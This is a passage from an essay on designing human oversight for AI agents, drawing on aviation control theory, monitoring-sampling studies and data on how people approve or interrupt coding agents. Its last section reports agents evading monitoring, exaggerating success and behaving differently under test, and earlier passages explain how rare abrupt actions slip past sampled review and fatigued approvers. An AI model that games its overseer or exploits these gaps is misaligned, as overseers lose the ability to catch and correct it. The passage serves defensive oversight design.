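Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 people and an eye tracker and found nearly the same relation. Participants had to press a key whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. They looked at irregular intervals and were two to three times as likely to look at a pointer near its threshold as at one 45 degrees away. They also followed the theory more closely when the fast dials were in the middle of the display than at the edges, which matters when designing a screen for watching several agents.

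Participants caught only 31 per cent of the crossings on the slowest dial, compared with at least 47 per cent on every other dial. They did so even though they looked at the slowest dial more often than the theory requires. One likely reason is that the theory is about reconstructing a signal afterwards, whereas the participants had to respond within half a second of each crossing.

Rare, abrupt actions escape this kind of monitoring because they have no maximum frequency W. An agent might work normally for a week and then delete a database with a single command. If the command takes two seconds and the overseer glances at the screen every ten minutes, the chance of seeing it run is 1 in 300. Logs help only after the event. If a reviewer reads a random one in 20 logged actions, a single harmful action has a 5 per cent chance of being read. If there are ten harmful actions, the chance that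 the reviewer reads at least one is 40 per cent.

Periodic checks are therefore suited to slow drift, such as a gradual rise in the share of requests passed on. Abrupt actions have to be checked before they take effect.

### What people do when they supervise agents

Permission prompts are meant to be such a check. The agent stops before running a command and asks a person to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they read plans more closely.

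The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

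People caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Requiring both checks would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but would have interrupted people at every prompt. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, a safety case that assumes people will catch most dangerous commands would need strong evidence for that assumption.

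*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from simulations that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe. The simulations include no human subjects, but they assume the kind of fatigue seen in the drop from 17 to 5 per cent.

Other studies record what people do after they let an agent start work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from volunteers. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a project) from the Copilot agent.

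| Source | What people did |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, newer users | approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions; interrupted 5% of turns |
| Anthropic, experienced users | approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions; interrupted about 9% of turns |
| Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code sessions | interrupted 4.5% of turns; corrected or objected after 45.7% |
| Sohail and colleagues, Copilot pull requests | gave no further instructions in 58%; otherwise a median of two rounds |

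Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often, so they seem to move from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in. This suits a control loop in which most mistakes are reversible, but it gives less protection against a single abrupt command.

Most corrections come after the agent has finished a turn. The median turn in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to read and react, but one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found the opposite a few months earlier in a much larger set of sessions, so which happens more often probably depends on the users and the version of the product.

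Human intervention is associated with better results but may not cause them. Developers accepted 78 per cent of the Copilot pull requests in which they had intervened and 62 per cent of the others. They may have given up on the worst pull requests without comment.

None of these figures measures gain or delay as the pilot models define them. To estimate an overseer's gain, a researcher would also need to know how large each error was and how strongly the person corrected it.

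### Practices that carry over

Boeing's assumptions might have held for a stabilizer that moved by itself with no other alarm. They failed in a situation that the tests didn't cover, and the assessment didn't state that limit. A test of an agent should therefore state the conditions under which its results hold, including the model version, prompt, harness, tools and task. It should also state the number of agents per reviewer, the time each review takes and the number of prompts in a session, since a catch rate from the first ten prompts doesn't apply to the sixtieth.

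Engineers should test the agent, its harness and its overseer together, because no part has a stability margin of its own. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the model and harness, and it also applies to the overseer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. One needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work to reach 76 per cent reliability, while the other needed 29.6 per cent. The paper also cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks. Engineers should therefore measure how many defects overseers catch instead of relying on the overseers' confidence.

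To measure that rate, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known failures into the stream of requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. The 737 MAX findings suggest doing this under a realistic load, with the usual number of other alerts.

A margin is necessary because delays vary. In the example of the customer requests, corrections of 8 per cent are a third of the stability limit when reviews take one day. If a backlog stretches reviews to two or three days, the loop remains stable, but only barely at three days. At four days, the limit falls to 6.4 per cent, so the swings grow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Slowing the agents works because they then complete fewer batches during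 each review.

Any change to the loop, even a seemingly minor one, calls for a new test. Raising the landing gear was routine, but it changed the YF-22's response to the stick. Testing in small steps doesn't always reveal a problem in advance either. Test pilots tried refuelling an F-14 in flight with a backup control system that moved the tail at less than a third of its usual speed. They approached the tanker in stages, and the aircraft handled well to within about five feet of the refuelling basket. On contact, it went violently out of control. Data from a later flight with a similar loss of control showed that the pilot's stick movements had tripled in the last seconds, as he switched from following the tanker to aiming at the basket.

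A company that gives an agent slightly longer tasks each week could have the same experience when it first lets the agent change a live system. The test has to include that step, in a copy of the system where failure does no harm. Even a good result is limited evidence, because the simulators did not reproduce the YF-22's oscillation.

Overseers also need to know when the agent changes mode, for example by switching strategy or losing part of its history. The National Research Council warns that pilots get into trouble when they suddenly take over from an autopilot, especially if it has been masking a change in the aircraft. Investigators think this happened near Roselawn, Illinois, in 1994. Ice had reduced the pilots' control over an ATR 72's roll. The autopilot masked the problem until it disconnected, and the pilots never regained stable flight.

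A thermostat agent could mask the effect of an open window in the same way, by running the heater at 95 per cent to keep the room at 21 degrees. The temperature would look normal until a person took over and returned the heater to its usual setting, and then it would fall. The harness should therefore show the person taking over both the output and what the agent has been doing to keep it normal.

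### An agent that adapts to its overseer

All these practices come from a field in which the operator and the designer want the same thing. A pilot adapts to the aircraft to fly it well, so the designer can count on the adaptation to reduce the error that matters. An agent may adapt to the overseer instead. If its training or instructions reward approval, the error it learns to reduce is the overseer's disapproval, and it may do so without doing better work. The overseer's reliance on particular signs of good work would then make those signs less reliable.

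This is the strongest objection to treating an agent like a pilot, and some evidence already supports it. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their sessions by the research group Transluce, which found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9 per cent of them and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8 per cent. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a careful measurement may not describe how they ordinarily behave.

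The best reply is that some safety claims need less trust in the agent than others:

| Kind of claim | Example | What the agent has to do for it to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Point prediction | the room's phase margin is 64 degrees | keep the control law it had in the test |
| Margin | the room stays stable if the agent's gain triples | keep its gain and delay within the tested range |
| Enforced limit | the harness allows at most 200 refunds a day, of at most $50 each | nothing, provided it can't change the harness |

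With an enforced limit on refunds and a one-day review, an agent can issue at most about $10,000 in refunds before anyone can react, whether through a misunderstanding, a fault or a hidden aim. An engineer can calculate that figure without a model of the agent.

The reply is incomplete because the limit covers refunds but not what the agent writes to customers. The loss also stays within $10,000 only if the first review finds the problem. If the reviewer misses it, the loss can grow by another $10,000 every day, so the total still depends on how well the overseer detects an agent that may have adapted to the review.

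Margins give weaker protection because they cover only changes of the kind and size that the engineer considered, such as a higher gain or a slower reply. An agent that pursues a different goal could act outside that range.

Some bounds apply to controllers that use feedback to adjust a system's caution. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves that such a controller can keep the average loss close to a chosen target even if it learns of each loss late. A delay of up to D decisions adds at most D/(t + 1) to the bound after t decisions, so a delay of 200 decisions adds at most 0.02 after 10,000 decisions. This result is useful when review is slow, but an average can hide one very large loss, and the controller can respond only to losses that somebody discovers.

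For an irreversible action, the limit has to apply before the agent acts. An organisation can require approval each time or withhold permission altogether. Withholding permission is safer, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands.
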